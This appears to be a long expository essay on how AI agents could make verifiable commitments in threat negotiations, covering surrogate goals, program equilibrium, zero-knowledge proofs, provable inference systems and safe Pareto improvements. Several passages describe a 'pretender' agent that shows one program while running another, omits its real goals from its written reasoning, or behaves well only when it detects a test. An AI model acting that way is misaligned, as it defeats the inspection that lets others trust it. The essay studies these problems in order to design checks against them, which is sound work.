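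Finally, the other side may have too few options to reward proof. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) reports that unravelling can fail when the receiver has only a few actions to choose from. Bob has two: threatening Alice's life and threatening to make a sphere. In the case where he needed to be 83% confident that an agent was an adopter, he would threaten the sphere without proof if 90% of silent agents were adopters. Adopters would then gain nothing by offering proof, so the pretenders would stay hidden among them.

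### When inspection reveals too much

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) analyses a case in which a state can't prove its strength without exposing a weakness. A proposer offers a responder part of a disputed territory, and they go to war if the responder refuses. To illustrate with numbers in place of the paper's symbols, the territory is worth 100, and each side loses 10 by going to war, whoever wins. A weak responder would win 30% of the time and a strong one 60%, so the weak responder expects 20 from fighting and the strong one 50.

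The proposer thinks there is an 80% chance that the responder is weak. If it offers 20, a weak responder accepts and the proposer keeps 80, while a strong responder fights and the proposer expects 30 from the war. Its average payoff is 70. An offer of 50 would avoid war but leave the proposer with 50, so it offers 20.

A strong responder could admit inspectors, and the proposer would then raise its offer to 50. But the inspectors would learn which of the responder's two sites is weak. If the proposer made a sneak attack on the weak site, it would gain 5 and the responder would lose 15. If it attacked the wrong site, it would lose 10, so it would attack only after an inspection rather than guess. The responder would end up with 35, less than it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

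The responder can avoid this by admitting inspectors only if the proposer has already bound itself to offer a strong responder 60 and to leave the weak point alone.

| What a strong responder does | Result | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses inspection | War | 30 | 50 |
| Admits inspectors without conditions | Agreement, then a sneak attack | 55 | 35 |
| Admits inspectors only if the proposer is bound | Agreement | 40 | 60 |

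Without an inspection, the proposer could not simply promise to give strong responders more, because weak responders would claim to be strong. If inspectors could measure the army without seeing the weak point, the responder would not need to attach conditions. Strong responders would prove their strength, and the proposer could infer that those who stayed silent were weak. The next section covers cryptographic proofs that hide the program, which aim to allow this kind of limited inspection.

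*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) generalises the idea. Each player submits a device that determines how the player will act and which other players will see its private information. Both decisions can depend on the other players' devices. If everyone submits the agreed devices, they all disclose their information and take the agreed actions. If one player submits a different device, the others share their information only with each other and punish that player.

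They prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome in which every type of every player expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. This includes every Pareto-optimal outcome. The theorem requires that players can't fake what they disclose, that everyone's device can respond to everyone else's, and that the devices bind their owners. The players also need a shared source of randomness.

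The theorem compares an outcome with punishment, which may be worse than what would happen if nobody had a device. Suppose the agreement gives every responder a share equal to its chance of winning, so a weak one gets 30 and a strong one 60. The proposer then averages 64, less than the 70 it would get without devices. It is still better off taking part, because the responder's device would respond to a refusal with war, which would leave the proposer with an average of 54.

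DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version that uses programs instead of abstract devices. Like Oesterheld's, these programs simulate one another and sometimes cooperate outright, so they don't need to be exact copies of one another. If they cooperate outright 1% of the time, a player can gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff by submitting a different program. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe all this as an ideal standard, since neither today's AI systems nor human institutions can make such commitments.

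### The danger of being read

An agent whose program others can read reveals how much it will concede. In the threat game, suppose Alice counts the threatened harm as a loss of 100 and thinks there is a 30% chance that Bob will carry out his threat. He demands 20, and she intends to pay. If he reads her program, he will see that she would pay anything up to 30, and he will demand 29.

A dormant surrogate goal would reveal more, because the sculptor with the platinum sphere could read exactly what wording activates it. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that the first agent to share its source code may expose its private information to an agent that has disclosed nothing.

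An adopter and a pretender both have reasons to refuse an inspection, so Bob can infer less from a refusal than the unravelling argument suggests, especially if he has made no commitment about how he will use what he learns.

One possible remedy is to build the agent in separate parts, so it can show others the part that fixes its strategy without showing the part that holds its private information. Another is for each agent to put a copy of itself in a shared, sealed computer. The copies read each other in full but report only what they have decided to do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything that another copy has refused to disclose, the computer deletes its contents. The agents would have to trust the computer and whoever built it.

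### Matching the program shown to the program running

Program equilibrium assumes that the program each player reads is the one that will act. In practice, Alice could show Bob an adopter's program and run a pretender's. Suppose Bob is certain that the program he reads has the surrogate goal, but is only 80% sure that Alice is running it, and assumes that any other program would be a pretender's. If he needs to be 83% sure that she has the surrogate goal, he will still threaten her life.

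Bob could ask for a copy of the agent and test it as often as he liked, but he would need to know that the copy was genuine. The copy might also detect that it was in a simulation and behave differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs can't detect how deep in a chain of simulations they are, because a program with that ability might cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game.

He could instead read the program directly from the memory of the machine Alice is using to talk to him. This would rule out a fake copy on that machine, but a modified version of her might be running elsewhere and making the decisions.

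Alice could also keep a log of her computations for Bob to check. If she had faked 1% of the steps and he recomputed 300 of them at random, he would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one fake. A log with no errors would be good evidence that she had run the program, but she could still have run something else alongside it. If Bob knew that the program left 40% of her machine's capacity unused, he could make her fill that capacity with puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check. This would fail if she had a faster way to run the program, or a second machine he didn't know about.

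A third party that both sides trust could host the program and refuse changes unless both agree. The two sides could also build a new agent together, where both can watch, and let it act for them. Each would then know what the new agent contained, but they would still have to agree on its design, and neither could be sure that the other had handed over control.

The host has one advantage over the other checks, which describe the machine only at the time of the check. Alice's owner could replace the program the day after one of those checks. The owner would be most tempted to do so just after Bob had committed himself to a sphere threat, so Bob would need some control over changes to the program until Alice had responded.

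### Reading a goal from a trained network

Even if Bob is certain which program is running, he may not be able to find its goals. The programs in the theory are a few lines long, and their rules can be read directly from the code. The behaviour of a modern AI system depends on billions of numbers set by training, none of which is labelled with a goal such as preventing platinum spheres. Levine says current training methods produce systems whose own engineers often can't understand their thinking, except by reading the text the systems write while reasoning. A pretender could leave its real goals out of that text, and newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down.

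Training records don't establish an agent's goals either. Levine points out that a system trained to earn a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, especially when used in conditions unlike its training. A developer could show Bob that it had rewarded a system for treating spheres as a loss, but Bob still wouldn't know what goal the system had learned.

Careful testing can reveal part of what an agent has learned. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that make nearly optimal choices across many altered versions of their environment. An observer who knows such an agent's goal can work out its model of the world by seeing when it changes its choice. For example, if a doctor wants only to cure the patient, an observer can work out how effective she thinks each treatment is from how probable a disease must be before she switches treatments.

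Bob has the opposite problem, because he doesn't know the agent's goal and can't infer it from behaviour alone without further assumptions. Researchers would also have to look inside the network, which is the work of a field called interpretability.

Finding the part of a network that represents platinum spheres would not distinguish an adopter from a pretender, because both have to represent them. Researchers would have much better evidence if they could change that part and predict the effect on the agent's choices. If they suppressed it, an adopter should stop paying to prevent spheres but respond to death threats as before. The predictions should also hold for kinds of threat that they did not use to find the part, and the method should expose networks that researchers had trained to pretend. Recent models often classify their situation as a likely test, so good behaviour during an inspection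 may not carry over to a real threat.

The hardest task would be to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides the goal when a threat is real. Current tools are far from able to do this. Levine describes the standard method of changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as often brittle and unreliable. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained systems will be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

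The three-step method that Oesterheld and colleagues tested would be easier to inspect than a goal learned in training, which Bob would have to find in the network. The method's rules are outside the model, so he could read the instructions for detecting and rewriting threats and check that the answering step receives only the rewritten text. He would still have to test how reliably the model follows the instructions and make sure that nobody removes them before his threat arrives.

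## Zero-knowledge proofs about an agent's goals

If Bob reads Alice's program, he may find out that she would pay 30 when he had planned to ask for 20. She would rather convince him that she responds to sphere threats as she does to death threats, and keep everything else private. Cryptographers have had a tool for this kind of problem since the 1980s, the zero-knowledge proof, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

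Such a protocol must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. It must also be sound, meaning that a prover who tries to convince him of a false statement almost always fails, however she cheats. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced an equally realistic record of the conversation without the prover's help, because the record then can't contain anything he didn't already have.

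### A proof small enough to check by hand

Claus Schnorr's protocol, from the late 1980s, lets Alice prove that she knows a secret number. In this example, all arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, and then they repeat. This cycle has 11 steps, so 2 has order 11.

Alice's secret is 7, and she publishes 2⁷ modulo 23, which is 13. Anyone can recover the 7 by listing the powers of 2 modulo 23 until 13 appears. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret on an ordinary computer. This is the discrete logarithm problem, and much of the internet's security relies on its difficulty.

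1. Alice picks a random number, called a nonce, and keeps it secret. Here it is 4, and she sends Bob 2⁴ = 16.
2. Bob picks a random challenge between 0 and 10, here 3.
3. Alice multiplies the challenge by her secret and adds the nonce, which gives 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. Exponents repeat every 11, so she sends the remainder, 3.
4. Bob checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³. The left side is 8. On the right, 13³ leaves 12, and 16 × 12 = 192 leaves 8, so he accepts.

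One run convinces Bob only partly, because a cheat who doesn't know the secret can prepare for one challenge. Suppose she guesses that Bob will pick 5. She chooses a response of 8 and works backwards to a first message of 18, since 18 × 13⁵ and 2⁸ both leave a remainder of 3. She passes if Bob picks 5, which happens one time in 11. Her chance of passing every run is 1 in 121 for two runs and 1 in 1,331 for three. Real systems draw the challenge from such a large range that a single run is enough.

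She can't prepare for two challenges without knowing the secret. After a first message of 16, the correct responses to challenges of 3 and 5 are 3 and 6. The responses differ by 3 and the challenges by 2, so twice the secret must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, and only 7 fits. Anyone who could give both responses could therefore work out the secret, which is also why Alice must never use a nonce twice.

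The cheat's trick also shows why Bob learns nothing about the secret. Bob can pick a challenge and a response at random, calculate the first message that fits them, and produce a record that looks exactly like a real one. The real conversation convinced him only because Alice had to send 16 before she knew he would pick 3.

Bob can't use his record to convince anyone else, since he could have made it up. This might suit Alice, who wants Bob to know about her surrogate goal but would rather hide it from other threateners. But Bob can make the record convincing by calculating his challenge from her first message with a hash function, a public formula for scrambling data. He then couldn't have chosen the challenge before seeing her message, so the record is evidence for everyone. Many systems deliberately have the prover calculate the challenge this way herself and publish one message that anybody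 can check.

### Sealing a value

Alice also needs to commit to a specific program before she proves anything about it. Cryptographers do this with a commitment scheme, which *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) compares to a sealed envelope. The scheme must be hiding, so that the receiver can't read the contents early, and binding, so that the sender can't change them.

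A cryptographic commitment is weaker than a game-theoretic one. In a game that Halpern and colleagues describe, one player seals one of two options in an envelope and the other guesses which it is. The first player then opens the envelope or destroys it. The cryptography does not force her to open it after a correct guess, and she would gain by destroying it if the rules did not count that as a loss.

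*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) uses a scheme that can seal a single binary digit with the same arithmetic as Schnorr's protocol. The scheme needs two public numbers, here 2 and 13, chosen at random so that nobody knows which power of 2 gives 13. Alice raises 2 to a random power to seal a 0, or 13 to a random power to seal a 1. If she publishes 16, Bob can't tell whether she calculated 2⁴ or 13¹⁰, because both leave a remainder of 16. To open the commitment, she reveals the exponent she used.

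If Alice knew both exponents, 4 and 10, she could open the commitment either way. But she could then also work out that 13 is 2⁷, because 7 is the only number from 0 to 10 that leaves a remainder of 4 when multiplied by 10 and divided by 11. Cheating is therefore as hard as solving the discrete logarithm problem.

Unlimited computing power would let Alice cheat in this scheme, but would never let Bob read the digit. Under the definition that Halpern and colleagues use, the sender can never cheat, but a receiver with unlimited computing power could read the contents. An agent that needs to keep secrets for decades might prefer the first kind of scheme, because its commitment only has to bind it until it has answered the threat.

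### Goethe's sealed price

Canetti and colleagues retell a story about the poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe, who wanted to know how much his publisher would pay to publish a poem. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and invited the publisher to make an offer. If the offer reached the minimum, the publisher would pay only the minimum, and otherwise there would be no sale. The publisher therefore had no reason to offer less than the poem was worth to him. But the lawyer leaked the minimum, so the publisher could offer exactly that.

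Cryptography can replace the lawyer. Suppose prices run from 0 to 7 and Goethe's minimum is 6, which is 110 in binary. He publishes a separate sealed commitment to each digit. If the publisher offers 7, Goethe opens all three and sells for 6.

If the publisher offers 4, Goethe has to prove that his minimum price is higher without revealing it. The prices above 4 are 101, 110 and 111 in binary, which all start with 1 and have at least one more 1. Goethe proves that he can open the first commitment as a 1 and at least one of the other two as a 1. The publisher learns that the minimum is 5, 6 or 7, which he would have learned from any honest refusal.

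To prove the "at least one" part, Goethe runs Schnorr's protocol on both remaining digits at once. He runs it honestly for the digit that is 1 and fakes the other run, which requires choosing its challenge in advance. The two challenges must add up to a number that the publisher picks, so Goethe can choose only one of them and can fake only one run. The publisher can't tell which run he faked.

### Hiding any set of rules

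A minimum price is a simple example of what economists call a mechanism, a set of rules that turns people's reports into an outcome. The work of Canetti and colleagues, which first circulated in 2023, covers mechanisms of any kind:

1. A public source supplies random digits, which the commitment scheme needs.
2. The designer publishes a commitment to the rules, together with a zero-knowledge proof that they have certain promised properties.
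3. The players check the proof and report their bids or other private information.
4. If the rules involve chance, the public source supplies more random digits.
5. The designer announces the outcome and proves in zero knowledge that the sealed rules produce it from those reports.
6. The players check this proof too.

The usual promises are that nobody loses by taking part and nobody gains by lying. Suppose a seller charges one hidden price for a 50% chance of getting an item and a second hidden price for the other 50%. A buyer gets each 50% chance if half their reported value is at least its price, but can't get the second without the first. If the prices are 5 and 2, a buyer who values the item at 8 gets nothing by telling the truth, because 4 is less than 5. By claiming a value of 10, the buyer is certain to get the item and pays 7. Telling the truth is always the buyer's best choice only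 if the first price is no higher than the second, and the seller can prove this without revealing either price.

Canetti and colleagues set four requirements for such a protocol:

- It must be *implementing*. A designer who follows the instructions can run any rules that have the promised properties, and will pass every check.
- It must be *committing*. If the checks pass, the outcome is the one produced by rules that the designer fixed before seeing the reports.
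- It must be *hiding*. Players can't tell apart two sets of rules that share the promised properties and give the same outcome.
- It must be *computationally unobtrusive*. Honest participants need little more computing power than if the rules were public.

No protocol can be perfectly hiding and perfectly committing without a trusted mediator. Canetti and colleagues therefore allow a small chance of failure, ε, and require protection only against cheats with computing power below a limit, B. They prove that for any ε and B, and any limits on the length and running time of the rules, some protocol meets all four requirements. The work required of honest participants grows only very slowly as B rises or ε shrinks.

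The theorem relies on some mathematical problem being too hard to solve in practice, such as the problem behind RSA, a widely used encryption system, or one called learning with errors. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but anyone who could break the protocol could use the same method to solve the problem it relies on. A large quantum computer could break the simpler versions that rely on discrete logarithms, so those would need replacing.

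### Letting the other side choose the test

The rules an agent follows when threatened are also hidden. Ideally, an agent would have a reputation for never giving in but still be willing to do so when the stakes were high enough, so it has a reason not to share its source code. A proposal for "zero-knowledge cooperation" tries to get around this with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets someone run calculations on data without decrypting it.

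Alice encrypts her program and sends it to Bob. He runs a test on the encrypted program. The test outputs 1 if the program looks trustworthy and 0 if not, and adds his digital signature to the result. The result is still encrypted with Alice's key, so Bob sends it back to her. She decrypts it, checks that it contains nothing but the 0 or 1 and the signature, and sends the decrypted result to Bob. He can trust the answer because she can't forge his signature.

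The weakness is that Alice sees the answer without knowing what Bob tested. He could have tested whether she would pay 64. If her limit is a whole number from 1 to 128, he can find it in seven rounds by halving the range each time. Some types of signature also contain random-looking digits in which his test could hide parts of her program, so she should insist on a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. Even then, she lets him choose which fact to learn, whereas with a zero-knowledge proof both sides know the exact statement in advance.

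The same proposal includes a way for an agent to share its history privately. After each game, someone publishes the result with random labels in place of the players' names. An agent can later prove to a chosen partner that one of the labels is its own. But an agent that cooperated in three games out of ten could reveal only those three. To prevent this, the proof would have to cover every game the agent had played.

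### The statement Alice would have to prove

Let π be Alice's program for answering threats. It takes a threat and a string of random bits, *r*, and answers "pay" or "refuse". The random bits allow her to pay only some of the time. Let *C* be her published commitment to π, and *S* a public list or description of surrogate threats. For each surrogate threat *s*, let τ(*s*) be a matching death threat, with the same demand and the same signs of whether the threatener is bluffing. Alice would have to prove:

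> I know a program π such that *C* is a commitment to π, and π(*s*, *r*) = π(τ(*s*), *r*) for every *s* in *S* and every *r*.

If the two answers agree for every string of random bits, Alice pays equally often in response to both threats. Bob learns that the two rates are equal, but not what they are.

He can choose between the threats without knowing the rate. Suppose he demands 100 and always carries out his threat if she refuses. Carrying out a death threat costs him 40, and carrying out a sphere threat costs him 39.

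| How often Alice refuses | Bob's average from a death threat | Bob's average from a sphere threat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86 | 86.1 |
| 50% | 30 | 30.5 |
| 90% | −26 | −25.1 |

The sphere threat is better for Bob in every row. The rate affects whether he should threaten her at all, but he knows no more about that than he did before she adopted the goal.

Alice's two refusal rates don't have to be exactly equal if the sphere costs Bob less. If it costs him 30, she can refuse sphere threats up to 7% more often than death threats, for instance 53.5% of the time instead of 50%, and he will still prefer to threaten the sphere. This margin doesn't depend on her refusal rate, so she could prove that she stays within it without revealing the rate.

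A program that refuses every threat would also satisfy the statement. Bob might suspect that Alice had also become less willing to give in to death threats when she adopted the goal, which is the kind of change that Baumann thinks threateners would want to punish. She could seal her old program before adopting the goal, then prove that the new one behaves the same when it faces a death threat and when it faces no threat. This would also avoid the conflict between credibility and non-interference, because Bob's evidence would no longer have to come from her everyday conduct. But he would need some reason to believe that the sealed program was the one she had really used.

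### Proving something about every threat

The word "every" makes the statement especially hard to prove. Canetti and colleagues assume that the designer can supply an ordinary mathematical proof of the promised property, which the cryptography then hides. They argue that a designer who knows a property holds must have some such proof. The assumption is reasonable for an auction, but nobody can prove how a large neural network would respond to every possible threat.

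The three-step method that Oesterheld and colleagues tested suggests a way around this. Suppose a public translator turns each sphere threat into the matching death threat, and leaves death threats unchanged, before the answering model sees the message. The model then receives the same text in both cases, so with the same random bits it gives the same answer, whatever is inside it. Alice would only have to prove that her sealed program sends every message through the translator. But publishing the translator would help the sculptor disguise an offer as a threat, and Bob would still have to test how reliably the translator recognised threats.

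Alternatively, Alice could prove the results of a test. South (2025), in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, develops zero-knowledge proofs of how well a model performs in an evaluation. These proofs don't reveal the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour. After Alice sealed her program, Bob could choose 150 matched pairs of threats at random, and she would prove that her answers agreed within each pair. If she treated 2% of the pairs differently, he would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. But random samples provide little evidence about rare kinds of threat, and a pretender would choose to treat those differently.

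### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof would show that the sealed program satisfies the statement, even to a verifier who thinks Alice is a liar. Bob also wouldn't have to decide whether she dreads spheres, since he cares only about how she answers.

The statement may be wrong for Bob's purposes, though. If τ matched each sphere threat with an implausible death threat that Alice always refused, she could prove the statement and still never pay to prevent a sphere. Bob would have to check τ before accepting the proof. He would also have to check that *S* includes the threat he plans to make, because Alice could prove the statement for spheres of 42.82 centimetres and ignore threats involving spheres of 42.83. Canetti and colleagues exclude claims that nobody can state precisely, such as whether a firm keeps to the spirit of a regulation. A claim about "anything that Alice would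 recognise as a sphere threat" may also be too imprecise.

Bob also needs to know that the sealed program controls what Alice does. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs for AI systems cover only a single run of a language model and leave out the rest of the agent, such as the tools it calls. Alice's model might correctly answer "pay", but other software could then fail to send the money.

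The protocol for hidden mechanisms partly solves this by requiring a proof with each outcome. If Alice has to prove that her sealed program produced her answer, Bob doesn't need to know what else is running on her machines. This works even if she pays only some of the time. Suppose she pays half the time, which she represents with a secret threshold of 4 for numbers from 0 to 7. When Bob threatens her, she seals a random number, 5, and he then sends one of his own, 3. The protocol writes these in binary, as 101 and 011, and combines them by putting a 1 wherever the digits differ, which gives 110, or 6. Alice pays only if the result is below her threshold, so she refuses and proves that she followed the rule without revealing her threshold or her random number. Neither side can control the result, because she sealed her number before seeing his and he chose his without seeing hers.

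This protocol would distinguish an adopter's refusal from a pretender's, because only the adopter could prove that it came from a fair draw. But Alice sees the result first. If the draw requires her to pay, she can stay silent or blame a network fault, just as the player in the envelope game can destroy the envelope. Canetti and colleagues assume that any publicly visible breach can be punished. Bob needs such punishment to be available too, because by the time he discovers that Alice was pretending, he has already committed himself to the sphere threat.

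### What the offer of a proof reveals

A zero-knowledge proof hides the prover's secrets, but not the statement she proves or the fact that she chose to prove it. Anyone who sees Alice's statement learns that they may be able to use spheres to get money from her.

Alice's offer of a proof may even reveal the refusal rate that the proof hides. Suppose half of all targets always give in to death threats, and the other half refuse half the time. Those who always give in never come to harm, so they gain nothing from a surrogate goal, and only the others will offer a proof. If Bob demands 100 and carrying out a threat costs him 40, he would expect to earn 65 by threatening a target he knew nothing about. If Alice offers a proof, he can infer that she refuses half the time and would expect to earn only 30 by threatening her life. He would expect 100 from a target who offers nothing, since that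 target appears to always give in. This differs from the unravelling argument, in which agents reveal what they prove, because the offer here reveals something the proof was meant to leave out.

Side effects of producing a proof can also leak secrets. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports a warning from the AI company Anthropic that the time taken to produce a proof could reveal information about a model's weights. If Alice's proofs took longer whenever she had come close to paying, Bob could learn about her limit by timing them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) shows that occasional failures to produce a proof also leak information if they depend on the model's hidden calculations. With enough attempts, an observer can use even rare failures to tell two models apart.

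### The cost for large neural networks

A language model performs billions of arithmetic operations for each token, the small unit of text it reads and writes, and a proof that it gave a certain answer must cover all of them. In 2025 such proofs were practical only for small models. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that can prove a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. For the much larger Llama-3 8B, noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* cites a 2025 figure of 150 seconds per token on a single processor core.

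Proving which model produced an answer took much less computation in 2026. On 2 November, Anthropic announced FlashProve, a system meant to let users check which model answered them, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the model on which Anthropic tested FlashProve. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another new system. The table combines Solberg's figures with the FlashProve figures from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

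| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, with about 32 billion weights |
| Speed on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Proving time compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times as long | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 135 MB for 4,096 tokens |
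| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, which is short for a negotiation, whereas Solberg has proved runs of 16,384. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply, which would be enough if Alice's answer were a single word. FlashProve always takes the model's most likely token and can't prove a random choice, so Alice would need a separate sealed draw if she paid only some of the time. Sable can prove random choices, but Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights.

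Both systems prove runs of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary models round their calculations in ways that vary with the hardware and software. Sable's whole-number version picks the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in a test of FlashProve, none of 192 replies from the ordinary model matched the whole-number version at every position. A proof about the whole-number version might not hold for the original, so Alice would have to let the whole-number version make her decisions.

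The test with 150 pairs of threats would require 300 proofs. By Solberg's figures, each proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents, so all 300 would take nearly eight hours on one graphics processor and cost about $19. But these systems publish the model's reply, so Bob could count how often Alice paid. To hide this, Alice would have to add another layer of proof that revealed only whether the two replies in each pair matched, which would raise the cost.

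Checking only a sample of the calculations is much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needs 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B, while committing to a record of the whole run takes about 6 milliseconds and producing a proof for a small part of it takes even less. Song also checks samples, so it can cover the ordinary model instead of a whole-number version. Such checks suit a customer who suspects that a provider has switched to a cheaper model, since that changes nearly every calculation. They suit Bob much less well, because Alice would need to change only one word, and at Song's default settings a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass.

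Researchers are also working on proofs of how a developer trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge, on models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Such a proof could confirm a developer's account of how it trained an agent, but not what goal the agent learned.

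## Promising actions instead of goals

Bob wouldn't need a proof about Alice's goals if she promised him particular actions and he could see whether she kept her word. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) call a promise about behaviour an ex post verifiable commitment if others can detect a breach by watching the game. A promise to pay 20 on Friday qualifies, unlike a promise to dread platinum spheres. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use such commitments to construct safe Pareto improvements, which originally depended on promises about goals.

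### Safe Pareto improvements

In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) consider players who have representatives play a game for them. The players trust their representatives to play well but can't predict what they will do. New instructions for the representatives are a safe Pareto improvement if they are certain to leave every player at least as well off as the original instructions would have.

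In the main example, two countries want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each appoints a commission, which decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both commissions will raise one.

| | Both countries armed | Neither country armed |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each (war) | 1 each |
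| One demands it, the other holds back | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both hold back | 1 each | 1 each |

Banning armies would not be a safe improvement. An unarmed commission always does better by demanding the desert, so both commissions would demand it and each country would get 1. A country that would have got 2 in the armed game would be worse off under the ban.

The countries therefore also tell their commissions to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions now face the same numbers as in the armed game. Where they would have gone to war, they clash without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. All other results stay the same. The unarmed clash has the same role as Alice's sphere, since the commissions try to avoid it although it does their countries little harm.

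Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions about how representatives play:

1. They never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. Removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
2. Once no dominated actions are left, they play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant turns one game into the other.

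The countries can see each other's armies, but they can't see how a commission feels about a clash. If one country secretly leaves its commission's goals unchanged, that commission always demands the desert, and the other commission, which dreads a clash, may hold back. The cheating country then gets 1 or 2. Secret contracts undermine strategic delegation for the same reason.

Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by assuming that the instructions are public and binding, and that each country's instructions depend on the other's. Sauerberg and Oesterheld object that an outsider would need to understand a representative's decision-making in depth to believe it had new goals. They think this is impossible when the people making the decision have a stake in the outcome.

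### Giving up an action

The simplest observable promise is a promise not to do something. In a simplified version of one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. The first can either take only its share or steal, and the second can either guard the resource or leave it open.

| | Second robot guards | Second robot leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| **First robot steals** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
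| **First robot takes its share** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

The first robot does better by stealing whether or not the second guards the resource, so the second guards it, and they get 1 and 2 respectively. If the first robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the second robot leaves the resource open and both get 4. The second side doesn't have to promise anything, but it must be able to detect theft.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of a lawyer negotiating a contract with a man who has no legal training. He insists on a simple contract because he fears loopholes, although a more flexible one could suit both of them better. The lawyer promises their friends that she won't use loopholes, and the friends' disapproval if she broke her promise would hurt her more than the loopholes would benefit her.

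This method doesn't solve Alice's problem. She would like Bob to give up harming her, but he would then lose the 20 that she might have paid him, so the change would not be safe for him.

### A token game

In a token game, the players first promise which real actions they will take for each combination of labels. They then choose their labels, for instance by writing them on slips of paper and turning the slips over together. The labels have no effect except through these promises.

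Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the players. Their example is "Chicken with Concede", in which two drivers race towards each other. Each can dare or swerve, and the second driver can also concede. The first driver's payoff is listed first.

| | Driver 2 dares | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 concedes |
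|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Driver 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so the first assumption rules out conceding. But conceding produces a total of 8, and no other outcome produces more than 6. The token game uses this extra value.

| Labels chosen | Payoffs in the original game | What the drivers then do | Payoffs in the token game |
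|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose "dare" | −9, −9 | They draw lots. With probability 5/12 both dare, and with probability 7/12 both swerve | −2, −2 on average |
| Driver 1 "dare", Driver 2 "swerve" | 5, 1 | Driver 1 dares, Driver 2 concedes, and Driver 1 pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Driver 1 "swerve", Driver 2 "dare" | 1, 5 | Driver 1 dares, Driver 2 concedes, and Driver 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both choose "swerve" | 3, 3 | Driver 1 dares, Driver 2 concedes, and Driver 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 |

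Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5, so the two games are isomorphic once conceding is ruled out. In the original game, a driver who dares instead of swerving gains 2 if the other swerves and loses 10 if the other dares. In the token game, the gain is 1 and the loss is 5. In both games, daring is the better choice only if the chance that the other driver dares is below one sixth. Drivers who would have dared in the original game should therefore choose "dare" in the token game, and neither ends up worse off than in the original.

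The drivers don't have to agree on what would otherwise have happened. If each expected to win 5, no fixed agreement could satisfy both, because they would need a total of 10, but both could still accept the token game. If they then both chose "dare", each would get −2 instead of −9.

The token game has to preserve some of the danger of a crash for the change to be safe for both drivers. Suppose they promised that two "dare" labels would also lead to 4 each. "Dare" would then always be better than "swerve", so both would choose it and get 4. A driver who would have won 5 in the original game would get 1 less.

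The drivers can choose their labels with sealed commitments and draw lots with a shared coin flip. Anyone watching can then check whether they took the promised actions and made the promised payments, without knowing what either driver wants.

### Disputes with nothing extra to share

Token games with payments can't help the two countries in the desert. Their payoffs add up to 2 in every peaceful outcome, and no outcome has a higher total. Raising one country's payoff after a peaceful outcome would therefore lower the other's, so the payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 have to stay the same. Multiplying every payoff by one number and adding another can't improve the −3 for war while leaving those three unchanged.

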